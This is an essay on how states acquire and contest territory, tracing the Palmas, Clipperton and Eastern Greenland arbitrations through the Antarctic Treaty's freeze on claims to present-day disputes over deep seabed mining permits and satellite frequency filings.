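The United States' claim also failed if discovery had given Spain only an inchoate title, because Spain then had to complete the title by occupying the island within a reasonable time and had not done so in 372 years. Huber also held that even if the inchoate title had survived until 1898, it could not prevail over another state's continuous and peaceful display of authority. In his view, such a display could defeat even an older, complete title.

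Huber reasoned that a sovereign may keep other states out of its territory, but in return must protect the rights of those states and their citizens there. If someone robs a Dutch sailor on an island that Spain claims but never visits, the Dutch government has nobody it can usefully hold responsible, yet Spain insists that nobody else may govern the island. Courts can protect an absent owner's land within a country, but there is no such authority above states, so Huber refused to treat sovereignty as an abstract right that exists without anyone exercising it.

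Huber also rejected the other two arguments. The treaty of 1648 confirmed what each side held and possessed, and a state does not possess an island because its sailors once saw it. He held that islands do not belong to a large country just because it is the nearest one. He gave maps little weight, partly because several of those in evidence showed islands near Palmas that did not seem to exist.

The arbitrator also had an alternative ground in case the Dutch evidence was too thin. The agreement between the two governments required him to award the island to one of them, so he could compare their claims without deciding whether either was sufficient by itself. The flag and coat of arms showed that the Dutch had at least begun to occupy Palmas, which gave them an inchoate title stronger than Spain's.

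Two of Huber's remarks matter for states that are not party to an agreement. In 1899 the United States sent the Netherlands a copy of its treaty with Spain, and the Dutch did not object to the lines around Palmas. Huber thought such silence might have some bearing where a title was only inchoate, but could not deprive a state of territory it actually governed. He also accepted that neighbours can agree on a line through barely explored land and so keep each other out. But he thought the natural test of whether a title was good against everyone was the actual display of authority.

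### Does a state have to keep earning its title?

The second part of Huber's rule drew criticism at once. The American lawyer Philip Jessup objected in 1928 that every state would have to keep re-examining its title to each part of its territory in case the law had changed. Crawford (2019), in *Acquisition and transfer of territorial sovereignty*, a chapter of a standard textbook, also notes the worry that the rule would threaten many titles and cause instability. Suppose a kingdom gained an empty mountain valley through a royal marriage in 1500, a way states no longer acquire land. On a strict reading of the rule, the kingdom's successor might lose the valley unless it kept sending officials there.

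The usual reply is that other rules largely decide such cases. The neighbours have probably recognised the border, or at least accepted it in silence, and the law does not presume that a state has abandoned land. Crawford cites the Pedra Branca case of 2008, in which the International Court awarded Singapore a rocky island with a lighthouse that had originally belonged to Malaysia's predecessor, the sultanate of Johor. Johor lost the island because one of its officials wrote in 1953 that Johor did not claim ownership, and because neither Johor nor Malaysia reacted while Singapore acted as sovereign. Kohen and Hébié note that the Court required conduct to show beyond doubt that sovereignty had passed.

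This reply seems right for settled borders. It does not protect an old title that nobody else has recognised and whose owner has never used it, but Spain's title to Palmas was of that kind, and it is hard to see what stability the law would have gained by preserving it.

Crawford also dislikes the term "inchoate title". He thinks title either exists or does not, though it may be weak, and that discovery means little unless occupation follows. He says the United States now holds that discovery alone gives no title of any kind. The US position was already awkward in the 1920s, because Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state who signed the Palmas agreement in 1925, had declined in 1924 to rely on discovery without settlement in Antarctica.

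### Clipperton, claimed from a ship

Clipperton is a barren coral atoll in the Pacific, more than 600 miles from Mexico. In 1858 a French businessman named Lockart obtained a concession to dig its guano for fertiliser, and the French government sent a naval lieutenant, Victor Le Coat de Kerwéguen, to claim it. On 17 November he declared, from a merchant ship about half a mile offshore, that it belonged to Napoleon III and his heirs for ever. The expedition surveyed the atoll carefully, and a few of the crew got ashore with difficulty. Three days later the ship sailed away, leaving no flag or marker. The French consul in Honolulu informed the Hawaiian government and had the declaration printed in English in a local newspaper.

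France then did nothing there for 39 years, and the guano concession came to nothing. In November 1897 a French warship found three men collecting guano for a San Francisco company. They raised an American flag, but the United States said it had no claim to the atoll. In December a Mexican gunboat arrived because of a false rumour that Britain wanted the atoll. Its crew replaced the American flag with a Mexican one. Mexico regarded Clipperton as its own and did not know that France had claimed it.

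In 1909 France and Mexico asked Victor Emmanuel III, the king of Italy, to decide their dispute. According to Time magazine, he deliberated "off & on for 22 years". The official French text of his decision is the *Sentence arbitrale au sujet du différend entre la France et le Mexique* (1931).

Mexico mainly argued that the Spanish navy had discovered Clipperton, that the atoll had belonged to Spain under a papal bull, and that Mexico had inherited it in 1836. The king answered that nobody had proved the discovery. Even if Spaniards had found the atoll, Mexico would have to show that Spain had actually used its right to add the atoll to its possessions, and there was no act of Spanish or Mexican authority there before 1897. The atoll was therefore *terra nullius* when Kerwéguen arrived.

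Mexico's second, stronger argument was that France had never really occupied Clipperton, so the atoll was still open in 1897. The king agreed that a state must actually take possession as well as intend to. Taking possession means bringing the place under the state's control so that it can enforce its authority there. That usually requires a local administration, but he regarded administration as only a means of getting control. In an uninhabited place, a state's control is undisputed from the moment the state appears there. France had therefore completed its occupation in November 1858.

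The king held that the rules of the Berlin Act, including Article 35, did not apply because they came after 1858, concerned African coasts and bound only the signatories. He found that the notice in Honolulu gave enough publicity. He also found that France had not lost the atoll by ignoring it, because France had never intended to give it up.

*Territorial Disputes*, a manual for Commonwealth lawyers, attributes the Clipperton result mainly to French discovery. This is an important misreading, because the king did not find that France had discovered anything. France won because its officer went to an empty place, claimed it for the state and made the claim public. The same proclamation issued from Paris, without the visit, would probably have failed.

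The decision is still hard to reconcile with Huber's. Three years earlier, Huber had held that a state must keep up its display of authority, while the king held that a state that had once acquired an atoll could neglect it for decades. The German law journal that printed the award in 1933 offered no detailed criticism and referred its readers to Huber. Part of the difference is in the facts, since the Dutch had a presence on Palmas for most of two centuries before 1898 and nobody had governed Clipperton before 1897. Crawford defends a light standard for places like Clipperton, arguing that if a state could lose a remote island merely by leaving it alone, others might be tempted to seize it, which would endanger the peace.

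The king's reasoning is weakest on notice. An excluded power can protect itself by protesting only if it hears of the claim, and a Honolulu newspaper was a poor way to tell Mexico. Mexico's lack of protest did not decide the case, but the choice of newspaper shows that protest is a less reliable safeguard than it looks for claims to places nobody visits.

Mexico kept a garrison on the atoll from about 1905. Supplies stopped during the Mexican Revolution, most of the inhabitants died, and in 1917 an American warship rescued a few women and children. The king did not mention the garrison, although it was by far the most serious occupation Clipperton ever had. The garrison arrived after the dispute had begun, and courts generally disregard what a party does after that point to improve its case.

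### Norway in Eastern Greenland

On 10 July 1931 Norway proclaimed its sovereignty over part of the east coast of Greenland, between 71°30' and 75°40' north. A few Norwegian hunters had raised their flag there on their own initiative two weeks earlier. Within two days Denmark, which regarded all of Greenland as Danish, took the matter to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice.

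Norway made a serious argument that Denmark owned only the parts of Greenland it had colonised, nearly all of them on the west coast, and that the rest was *terra nullius*. According to the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Legal Status of Eastern Greenland* (1933), no European had landed on the disputed coast until 1822. Danish expeditions had explored it since, but Norwegians had hunted there and run a weather station for much of the 1920s.

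Denmark relied on a long paper record and on its activity elsewhere on the island. The medieval Norse settlements disappeared before 1500, but the kings of the joint Danish-Norwegian monarchy kept claiming Greenland. New colonies followed from 1721. A concession of 1723 covered "the whole country of Greenland", and later ordinances banned unauthorised trade there. The 1814 treaty in which Denmark gave up Norway expressly excluded Greenland from the transfer. In 1863 Denmark granted an Englishman a concession for trading stations on the east coast, on condition that the stations came under Danish sovereignty.

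The Court said that a state relying on continued authority, rather than on a particular act such as a treaty of cession, must show both the intention and will to act as sovereign and some actual exercise or display of that authority. Denmark plainly had the intention. On the exercise of authority, the Court noted that tribunals had often accepted "very little in the way of the actual exercise of sovereign rights" if the other side could not show a better claim, especially in thinly populated or unsettled country. No other state had claimed sovereignty over Greenland before 1931.

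On that standard, laws and concessions that covered the whole island counted as a display of authority even where no official was present to enforce them. Norway said that "Greenland" in the old documents meant only the colonised west coast. The judges gave the word its ordinary geographical meaning and required Norway to prove a different one, which it could not do. Denmark needed to show only that it held a valid title just before the Norwegian proclamation. By then it had become more active, passing laws in 1925 on hunting and on the administration of the whole island.

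On 5 April 1933 the Court declared Norway's occupation "unlawful and invalid". The vote was 12 to 2, according to a brief report in the Evening Post, *Norway and Denmark* (1933). Between 1915 and 1921 Denmark had asked several governments to accept its position in Greenland. The Italian judge Dionisio Anzilotti, one of the two dissenters, took this as a sign that Denmark was trying to extend its sovereignty to the whole island and so did not already have it. Cavell, a historian at the Canadian foreign ministry, thinks documents found since suggest he was right, though she adds that the decision could still stand on other grounds.

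### What Ihlen promised

The most obvious of those grounds is a conversation in 1919. The Paris Peace Conference was about to consider who should have Spitsbergen, an Arctic archipelago that Norway wanted. On 14 July the Danish minister in Norway told the Norwegian foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, that Denmark would not oppose Norway's claim and hoped Norway would make no difficulties over Danish sovereignty in the whole of Greenland. On 22 July Ihlen replied that Norway would make none, and he wrote down his reply.

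Norway later argued that a foreign minister could not give away such a right in conversation. The Court disagreed, holding that a foreign minister's reply to another state's diplomat on a matter within his responsibilities binds his country. The judges treated the Norwegian minister's reply as a promise not to contest Danish sovereignty, rather than as recognition that Denmark already owned Greenland. That promise barred Norway from occupying part of the territory.

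Kohen and Hébié note that lawyers still dispute whether the Ihlen declaration was a promise by one side or a tacit agreement between two. In context it looks like a bargain, since Norway obtained Spitsbergen by treaty the following year. If so, the declaration binds Norway much as Tordesillas bound Castile, and it has little bearing on states that made no promise. Only the first half of the Court's reasoning would have applied to a country that had never given Denmark such an assurance.

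Denmark's title came up again in 2025 and 2026, when President Donald Trump pressed for American control of Greenland. He argued mainly from security, but in January 2026 he also questioned Denmark's right of ownership, saying that it rested on a boat having landed there hundreds of years ago and that Americans had landed there too. Denmark won in 1933 because of two centuries of legislation and administration, the lack of any competing claim, and Norway's promise, not because of a landing. The United States had made a similar promise in 1916, when it bought the Danish West Indies and declared that it would not object to Denmark extending its interests to all of Greenland. The judges in 1933 did not consider what Greenlanders wanted, but any lawful transfer today would have to.

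### How much occupation is enough

The amount of occupation a state needs depends partly on the place. On Clipperton one visit was enough, because there was nobody to govern. Palmas had permanent inhabitants, so Huber thought a real sovereign could hardly have gone very long without some act of administration, and Spain's complete lack of such acts counted heavily against it. Most of Greenland was empty and hard to reach, so laws made in Copenhagen could largely take the place of the magistrates or tax collectors a state would use elsewhere.

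How much a state must do to hold territory also depends on what its rival has done there. In 1953 the International Court decided between Britain and France over the Minquiers and Ecrehos, groups of rocks and islets near Jersey. Both sides had some evidence, so the judges had to compare it closely. Britain won largely because the Jersey authorities had, for example, held inquests on bodies found there and taxed the fishermen's huts. Against a rival with a similar record, Denmark's laws might not have been enough to hold the east coast of Greenland. If Norway had sent a magistrate and a few policemen there in 1890, and Denmark had not objected, the 1933 case would have been much harder to decide.

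The early claims that did best in court took little effort and were to places where no rival was active. This gives some support for moving early, especially on empty, remote land. But a state can still lose such a claim to any rival that starts governing the place openly and meets no protest. Speed also stops helping once a dispute begins. In Palmas, Huber ignored events after 1906. Mexico gained nothing from its garrison on Clipperton, and Norway's proclamation, made after more than a decade of argument with Denmark, led only to a lawsuit.

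The losing states all complied. Norway gave up the coast and a second occupation further south, which it had proclaimed in 1932. Mexico took longer to comply. Its newspapers at first accepted the award as binding, but the Auckland Star's *Pacific Isle Award* (1933) reported that this reaction had reversed by January 1933. A year later Mexico removed the atoll from the list of national territory in its constitution. Lorente Sariñena and Speckman (2023) find that the loss still has a prominent place in Mexican nationalist memory.

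This good record partly reflects which disputes reach a judge. Palmas had 88 taxpayers, Clipperton had no permanent population, and Eastern Greenland was of interest mainly to hunters and explorers. Governments can accept losing places like these. Britain refused arbitration over the Shire in 1890, when it had the stronger navy and cared a lot about the result. An early claim to something very valuable is more likely to meet a refusal like Britain's than to be settled by a ruling like Huber's.

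## Antarctica, where claims were frozen by agreement

Britain met a refusal of this kind itself after it asked the International Court of Justice in May 1955 to decide who owned the Antarctic Peninsula and the land around it. Argentina and Chile claimed much of the same area. According to the Court's *Antarctica (United Kingdom v. Chile)*, Chile replied that the application was unfounded and that the Court had no jurisdiction. Argentina also declined to take part, and the Court dropped both cases in March 1956. Less than four years later, all three countries signed a treaty that left the question of ownership open.

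Antarctica had no inhabitants, so here, unusually, claimants who spoke of vacant land were right. Sealers and explorers first saw the continent around 1820.

### The seven claims

Most of the claims are wedges that run between two lines of longitude to the South Pole.

| Claimant | Formal claim | Sector | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1908, redrawn 1917 | 20°W to 80°W | Discovery, regulation of whaling |
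| New Zealand | 1923, by a British order | 160°E to 150°W | Expeditions of Ross, Scott and Shackleton |
| France | 1924 | 136°E to 142°E | Dumont d'Urville's landing in 1840 |
| Norway | 1931 (Peter I Island) and 1939 | 20°W to 45°E | Exploration and whaling |
| Australia | 1933, by a British order | 45°E to 136°E and 142°E to 160°E | Discovery, Mawson's expeditions |
| Chile | 1940 | 53°W to 90°W | Inheritance from Spain, nearness |
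| Argentina | 1942, present limits 1946 | 25°W to 74°W | Inheritance from Spain, nearness, a weather station since 1904 |

Britain first claimed Antarctic territory in a 1908 document that put the northern edge at 50° south. Hayton (1956) notes in *The “American” Antarctic* that this seemed to include a large part of mainland Argentina and Chile. Britain corrected the mistake nine years later.

Britain's sector covers all of Argentina's and all but the westernmost ten degrees of Chile's. All three countries claim the area between 53°W and 74°W, which contains most of the Antarctic Peninsula, the part of the continent with the mildest climate and easiest access. Nobody has formally claimed Marie Byrd Land, the region between 90°W and 150°W, which ships could hardly reach.

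Fear of rivals sped up several of these claims. In the late 1920s the Australian explorer Douglas Mawson urged his prime minister to act quickly because Norway was fitting out a ship that might enter the Australian sector, and he warned that he could take his plans to America instead. Mawson got his expedition, and in January 1930 he met the Norwegian expedition at sea. The two leaders agreed to keep to their own sides of 45°E, which is still the boundary between the Australian and Norwegian claims.

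The claimants also had a reason to accept each other's evidence. In a report now in the National Archives of Australia, a British committee concluded that France's title to Adélie Land was valid, because any argument against it would also damage some of Britain's own claims. Britain, France, Norway, Australia and New Zealand now recognise one another's sectors, but almost no other state recognises any of them.

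### Spain's inheritance

Argentina and Chile argue that Antarctica was not ownerless when British sailors arrived, because the pole-to-pole lines of 1493 and 1494 had already given it to Spain. When the South American republics broke away from Spain, they took over its territory as it stood in 1810. This use of *uti possidetis* follows Spain's legal boundaries rather than the land it actually held.

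Chile also has a grant that Charles V allegedly made in 1539, giving Pedro Sánchez de Hoz the land from the Strait of Magellan to the pole. The grant later passed to Pedro de Valdivia, the conqueror of Chile. Fundación Futuro's *Territorio Antártico Chileno* (2017), a timeline for Chilean readers, starts with Tordesillas and includes this grant, but adds that Sánchez never took up his post.

These are purely paper claims. The grant of 1539 came about 280 years before anyone is known to have seen the continent, and Spain did nothing there. Mexico made a similar argument for Clipperton and lost. The 1494 line also supports Chile's claim much better than Argentina's. All of Chile's sector is on Castile's side, but at least a third of Argentina's would have been Portuguese, since the estimates given earlier put the line between about 43°W and 49°W.

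Argentina has better evidence on Laurie Island, in the South Orkneys, where it has run a weather station since 1904, four years before Britain's first formal claim. Britain answers that the station originally belonged to a Scottish expedition and that Britain consented to the transfer.

### The Hughes doctrine

In April 1924 Hughes, the American secretary of state, wrote to Norway about lands that the explorer Roald Amundsen might find in the Arctic. He refused to accept that an explorer could acquire them for his country by a ceremony, and he applied the same rule to Antarctica that year. *History of United States Policy in Antarctica* (Reynolds 1963), a talk by a State Department official, quotes his view that discovery and a formal taking of possession give no valid claim "unless the discovery is followed by an actual settlement of the discovered country".

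This test was stricter than the one courts applied a few years later to Clipperton and Eastern Greenland. In 1924 it disqualified practically every country from claiming land in Antarctica, including the United States. American sailors had explored the Peninsula in the 1820s, and a naval expedition under Charles Wilkes had charted some 1,500 miles of coast in 1840, but no Americans had settled there.

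The United States told Britain in 1934 and France in 1939 that it recognised no claims in Antarctica. It made none of its own but reserved its rights. In 1930 Senator Millard Tydings had proposed claiming the land that Richard Byrd had just explored by air, since it might be valuable in 50 or 100 years.

The United States had sound reasons not to make a claim. American expeditions had worked all over the continent, and claiming one wedge would have weakened any argument for free access to the rest. Hayton (1960) observes in *The Antarctic Settlement of 1959* that the existing claimants would have been pleased to see the United States take Marie Byrd Land, the obvious candidate, because it would have tacitly endorsed the division into sectors by doing so.

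The Soviet Union took much the same position. It relied on the voyage of Fabian von Bellingshausen, who sailed round Antarctica for the Russian navy between 1819 and 1821, and in 1950 it declared it would not accept any settlement made without its participation. It then built stations in the sector claimed by Australia without asking Australia's permission. Both powers still maintain what Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* calls a "basis of claim".

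### From gunfire to a standstill

After 1945 Britain, Argentina and Chile built rival huts on the Antarctic Peninsula and equipped them with flags, coats of arms and working post offices. From 1949 the three governments promised each year not to send warships south of 60°S, apart from their usual movements. But in 1952 Argentines fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party trying to land, and in 1953 the British pulled down an Argentine and a Chilean hut on Deception Island.

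Britain offered four times between 1947 and 1954 to go to court over its Antarctic claim. The article *National Encounters with the International Court of Justice* suggests that it may have been lucky that its rivals refused, because Britain might never have agreed to shelve its claim if it had won.

The United States proposed in 1948 that it and the seven claimants should own Antarctica jointly. Few liked the idea, and it left out the Soviet Union. Chile responded by proposing a "standstill", under which everyone would put the question of claims aside for five to ten years while scientists travelled freely. Governments redrafted the proposal for years without result.

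Scientists then showed that it could work. During the International Geophysical Year, from July 1957 to December 1958, twelve countries ran Antarctic stations on the understanding that none would gain politically from doing so. In May 1958 the United States invited the other eleven to negotiate a treaty. All twelve signed it in Washington on 1 December 1959.

### Article IV, step by step

The core of UK Foreign Office's *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961) is Article IV, which has two paragraphs. The first protects what each state already had:

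- A claimant does not give up its claim by signing.
- A state with only a basis for a claim, such as the United States, does not give that up or weaken it.
- A state that recognised or rejected another's claim can go on doing so.

Under the second paragraph of Article IV, nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can serve as a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying" a claim, and nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

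Vostok is a Russian station in the middle of the Australian sector. Under the ordinary rules, decades of Russian activity there could build a Russian title, and Australia would need to protest regularly to prevent that. Under Article IV, the activity does not support a Russian claim, and Australia's claim does not weaken if it fails to protest. Nor does France need to keep a garrison in Adélie Land to preserve its claim there. The article suspends Huber's doctrine, under which a state could gain title to a territory by governing it and lose title by neglecting it.

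The freeze removes most of the legal reason to occupy early. Hayton points out that the scientists' understanding ended with 1958 and the treaty took effect only on 23 June 1961, so activity in between could still count toward a claim. A practical reason also remains, because a state with a runway and a winter crew would be hard to move if the treaty ever collapsed, whatever the legal status of its station.

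The treaty also gave states a new reason to build stations. Its twelve original signatories have a permanent vote at its meetings. Any other party can vote only while it does "substantial scientific research" in Antarctica, for instance by setting up a station, and seventeen more states have qualified. A station now gives a country a say in how everyone uses Antarctica, without preventing other countries from having a say too.

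The ban on new claims binds only the parties, so in principle an outsider could still claim Marie Byrd Land, though none has. Any member of the United Nations can join the treaty, and 58 states now belong to it, whereas France and England were never invited to sign the Treaty of Tordesillas. Even so, some outsiders resented the arrangement. India tried to bring Antarctica before the UN in 1956 and 1958, and Malaysia attacked the treaty there from 1983 as a rich countries' club, before joining it in 2011.

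### Why twelve governments agreed

In 1959, nobody knew of any resource on the continent that was worth the cost of extracting. Stations were expensive and needed resupply every summer, so a race for territory would have cost all the claimants a great deal for an uncertain return. Whales were the valuable resource, but Article VI of the Antarctic Treaty did not change rights on the high seas, and whaling fleets went on to destroy most of the stocks.

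Security mattered more to the two largest powers. The treaty bans military bases and weapons tests, and Article VII lets any voting party send observers to any station at any time. The Soviet Union accepted these inspections nearly three decades before it let American inspectors visit its missile sites. The Soviet Union and the Latin American states refused to give the International Court compulsory jurisdiction, so disputes go there only if all sides consent.

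The chance of a later review probably helped too. Under Article XII, any voting party could ask for a conference once the treaty had been in force for thirty years, and a state could leave if changes approved there did not take effect. Before then, Hayton notes, the original signatories could not withdraw. The thirty years ended in 1991, and no government has asked for a conference. Forethought, in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), suggests expiry dates as one way to make deals between AI powers more modest. The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date, though it became easier to reopen after thirty years.

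### How a mining treaty became a mining ban

The treaty does not mention minerals. In 1973 a drilling ship found traces of gas under the Ross Sea, and the oil crisis began the same year. Bernhardt (1975), a State Department lawyer, warned in the article *Sovereignty in Antarctica* that the treaty had only suspended the claims, and that the traditional rules on acquiring territory would largely decide them in the end.

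The parties spent most of the 1980s negotiating rules for mining. Their convention, adopted at Wellington in June 1988, would have allowed mining only in areas that a commission opened by consensus, and would have given the claimants special places on the committees supervising each area. In effect, the convention needed every claimant's ratification to enter into force.

Australia announced in May 1989 that it would not sign the convention, and France soon took the same position. Two oil spills had turned public opinion, one from an Argentine supply ship off the Peninsula in January and the other from the *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska in March. Australia's treasurer, Paul Keating, also objected that the convention did not guarantee Australia royalties from mining in its own sector. The convention never came into force.

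The Protocol on Environmental Protection replaced it. The parties signed it in Madrid in October 1991, and Article 7 bans all mineral activity except scientific research. The first draft would have let a single voting state block any change to the ban indefinitely. The United States refused to sign until the others added a way out of the ban after fifty years.

Those fifty years run from January 1998, when the protocol took effect, to 2048. Neither the ban nor the treaty expires then, though journalists often report that one or the other does.

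| | Antarctic Treaty | Environmental protocol |
|---|---|---|
| One voting state can call a review conference | Since June 1991 | From January 2048 |
| Votes needed there | Majority of parties present, including a majority of voting states | Majority of parties, including three-quarters of the 26 voting states of 1991 |
| Ratifications needed | All voting states | Three-quarters of voting states, including all 26 |
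| A state may give notice to leave | If the change is not in force after 2 years | If the change is not in force after 3 years |
| Departure takes effect | 2 years later | 2 years later |

At least 20 of those 26 states, or three-quarters, would have to vote for mining before any state could leave. Even if a conference in 2048 approved it, no state could leave before 2053. The ban also stays until another binding minerals regime is in force, and that regime must protect every position preserved by Article IV. Any voting state can block a change before 2048, and each of the 26, including all seven claimants, can block one afterwards.

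### Strains in 2025 and 2026

Decisions at the annual consultative meetings need every voting state's agreement, which is getting harder to reach. At Hiroshima in May 2026, nearly everyone wanted to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species. According to The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026), the proposal failed because China called it premature and Russia sided with China. The meeting also adopted no binding limits on tourists, almost 120,000 of whom had visited in the 2024–25 season.

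The parties also disagree about who should have a vote. *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (Jiji Press) reports that they turned down Canada, Belarus and Turkey, and that Ukraine demanded that Russia release a Ukrainian scientist. Russia disputed the charge. The meetings have become slightly more open. Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea pushed for faster publication of the minutes, and *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026) traces their campaign to the 2025 meeting in Milan. The Hiroshima report came out in record time.

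### Does the freeze hold only while nobody wants anything?

Sceptics can point to whales, which everyone wanted and the treaty left out, and to krill, small crustaceans that penguins and whales eat and that fishing companies turn into feed and oil. A separate commission manages krill fishing under a 1980 convention, and it also works by consensus. Its members left Hobart in October 2026 without new marine reserves or revised fishing rules, while pressure to expand the catch grew, according to *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026). The western Peninsula was among the areas they failed to protect, according to *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026).

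But the commission's overall catch limit still worked in 2025, when the fishery reached it early and closed for the season. No state has used its fishing to support a claim to land. The parties have become less able to make new rules, but the freeze on claims has needed no new decisions since 1961.

Minerals are a harder test, but so far only a partial one, because nobody has yet found a deposit that would be profitable to mine. In the 1980s, when the parties thought Antarctic oil might be valuable, they negotiated over who would regulate it and did not resume competing for territory. Keating's complaint about royalties shows that the claims still mattered. Russia's seismic surveys in the Weddell Sea, where the British, Argentine and Chilean sectors overlap, have made other parties suspicious, though Russia describes the work as science. If someone did find a large and profitable oilfield,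 the veto that protected the ban from a single government would not stop that government from drilling.

The best evidence that the freeze can survive a serious quarrel is the 1982 Falklands War between Britain and Argentina. In June, British forces removed an Argentine station from Southern Thule, at about 59½° south, just outside the treaty area, which starts at 60°. Neither side attacked the other's stations inside that area, and both kept attending the treaty's meetings.

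## Claims to the seabed, orbits and the Moon today

The Antarctic Treaty suspended claims that seven governments had already made. States ruled out ownership of the deep seabed and outer space before anyone had much to own there. Governments and companies now seek something narrower, such as a permit to mine one area, priority in using certain radio frequencies, or a zone that others should stay out of. Any of these could keep a rival away almost as well as a border, if the rival respected it.

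### Mining the deep seabed

The Clarion-Clipperton Zone is a part of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico that no country owns. It is named partly after Clipperton, the atoll that France won in 1931. Potato-sized nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese cover much of the zone's floor.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) makes the seabed beyond national limits, and the minerals in it, "the common heritage of mankind". Under Article 137, no state may claim sovereignty over any of it, and no state, company or person may appropriate any part. Members also agree not to recognise such claims, or mineral rights obtained outside the Convention's system. The International Seabed Authority, which has about 170 members, runs that system. It signs exploration contracts with companies and agencies that a member state sponsors, and each contract keeps other contractors out of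 its area. China sponsors more of these contracts than any other country. The members are still negotiating the rules for commercial mining, so none has begun under the Authority.

The United States has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. President Reagan rejected its mining provisions in 1982, and the Senate has not approved the 1994 revision. Congress had already passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes the Act as an interim measure for the period of the UN negotiations. Under the Act, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) can license American citizens and companies to explore and mine the international seabed. The Act treats mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, and expressly disclaims any American sovereignty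 or ownership there. NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984, but it had never issued a permit for commercial mining.

On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered his agencies to speed up these permits, partly to counter China's influence over seabed minerals. Within a week The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, had applied through its American subsidiary. In January 2026 NOAA changed its rules to let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit at the same time. The company filed a new application the next day, raising its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Lithuania. *NOAA Publishes TMC USA’s Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026) puts the nodules there at 619 million tonnes. The company has also applied to explore a second area of about 122,000 square kilometres. Three other companies have applied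 for exploration licences in the zone.

NOAA had granted The Metals Company nothing by 9 November 2026, although the company expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). This was probably optimistic, because in August NOAA still had to certify the mining application, publish a draft environmental study for public comment and make its final decision. Van Dyke, in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, reports a slower timetable from a NOAA official, Erik Noble, who promised an industry conference in Japan that the first mining permit would come within twelve months.

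NOAA certified the exploration application for the second area in May, which led two conservation groups to sue in September, arguing that the agency had not let the public see the relevant studies (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

### Who would recognise an American permit

Soon after the order, the Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, objected that no state may mine the international seabed outside the Convention. China's foreign ministry said the order broke international law, and France also objected. In July 2025 the Authority's council asked its legal and technical experts to check whether existing contractors were keeping to their contracts, a request clearly aimed at The Metals Company.

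Nearly every country has joined the Convention, whereas Tordesillas left nearly everyone out. The United States, the strongest naval power, has not joined, so the Convention cannot bind it as a treaty. Critics of the United States argue that the rule against unilateral mining has become customary law, and they can point out that the country voted for a 1970 UN resolution calling the seabed the common heritage of mankind. In the 1980 Act, Congress responded that the United States had expected a later treaty to define that principle, but the United States then rejected the Convention, which did define it.

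Legal 500 says only that American permits "arguably" violate customary law, and this caution seems right. The United States accepts that nobody can own the seabed. But since before the Convention took effect, it has objected to the idea that only the Authority can allow mining, and a state that objects consistently while a custom is forming is usually not bound by it.

A permit would do little to keep others out, because under the 1980 Act it is exclusive only against other Americans and citizens of states that have a reciprocal arrangement with the United States. Several states used to have one, and in 1984 the United States agreed with Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain to avoid overlapping mining areas. All seven have since joined the Convention, and recognising an American permit now would breach its Article 137. The United States would have to seek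 recognition from states outside the Convention, such as Turkey and Israel.

An American permit would give The Metals Company no claim that China had to respect if a Chinese contractor sent a ship into the permit area. The company does have some protection there from the Authority because, according to Legal 500, parts of the area overlap with exploration contracts that its subsidiaries hold under the sponsorship of Nauru and Tonga. If the Authority ended those contracts, it could offer the same seabed to someone else.

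Recognition would matter again when the company tried to sell its metal. It has tested its processing at a smelter in Japan, whose government has promised not to recognise title to minerals mined outside the Convention. A rival claimant or an environmental group might ask a court in a member state to stop a shipment. Nobody has tried this, and some member states may lack domestic laws that would let a court act.

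Minerals also favour whoever moves first more than land does. Norway had to leave the part of Greenland it occupied, but nodules cannot be put back once sold, and new ones grow by a few millimetres in a million years. Early mining could therefore be irreversible even if the permit bound nobody. But 65,000 square kilometres is less than 2% of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, and at ten million tonnes a year the company would need about sixty years to collect 619 million tonnes. A country that waited a decade for better rules would still find most of the nodules there, unless many companies started at once. Nine companies are reportedly in talks with the Trump administration.

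### How a filing reserves part of the sky

In 1976 several countries on the equator declared at Bogotá that each owned the part of the geostationary orbit above its territory. A satellite in this orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, seems to stand still over one spot. Other states ignored the claims, and Article II of the Outer Space Treaty (1967) bars national appropriation of outer space.

But satellites need radio frequencies, and two systems using the same ones can interfere with each other. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with 194 member states, manages this through rules its members have accepted by treaty. As ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems* explains, a government publishes its plans for a system, works with the governments behind other systems to resolve possible interference, and then has the frequencies recorded in an international register.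 Governments that file later must adjust their systems to suit the earlier ones.

A government can file without having a satellite, and filing costs very little compared with building one. Governments therefore filed for systems they had no real plan to launch, which the industry calls "paper satellites". In the late 1980s Tonga, which had no space programme, filed for sixteen geostationary positions. It kept about six after protests and set up a company to lease them out.

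The ITU's main remedy was a rule that a government loses its priority if it doesn't bring its frequencies into use within seven years of filing. This rule was too easy to satisfy for a constellation, a group of satellites working together in lower orbits, because one satellite operating for ninety days was enough to preserve a filing for thousands.

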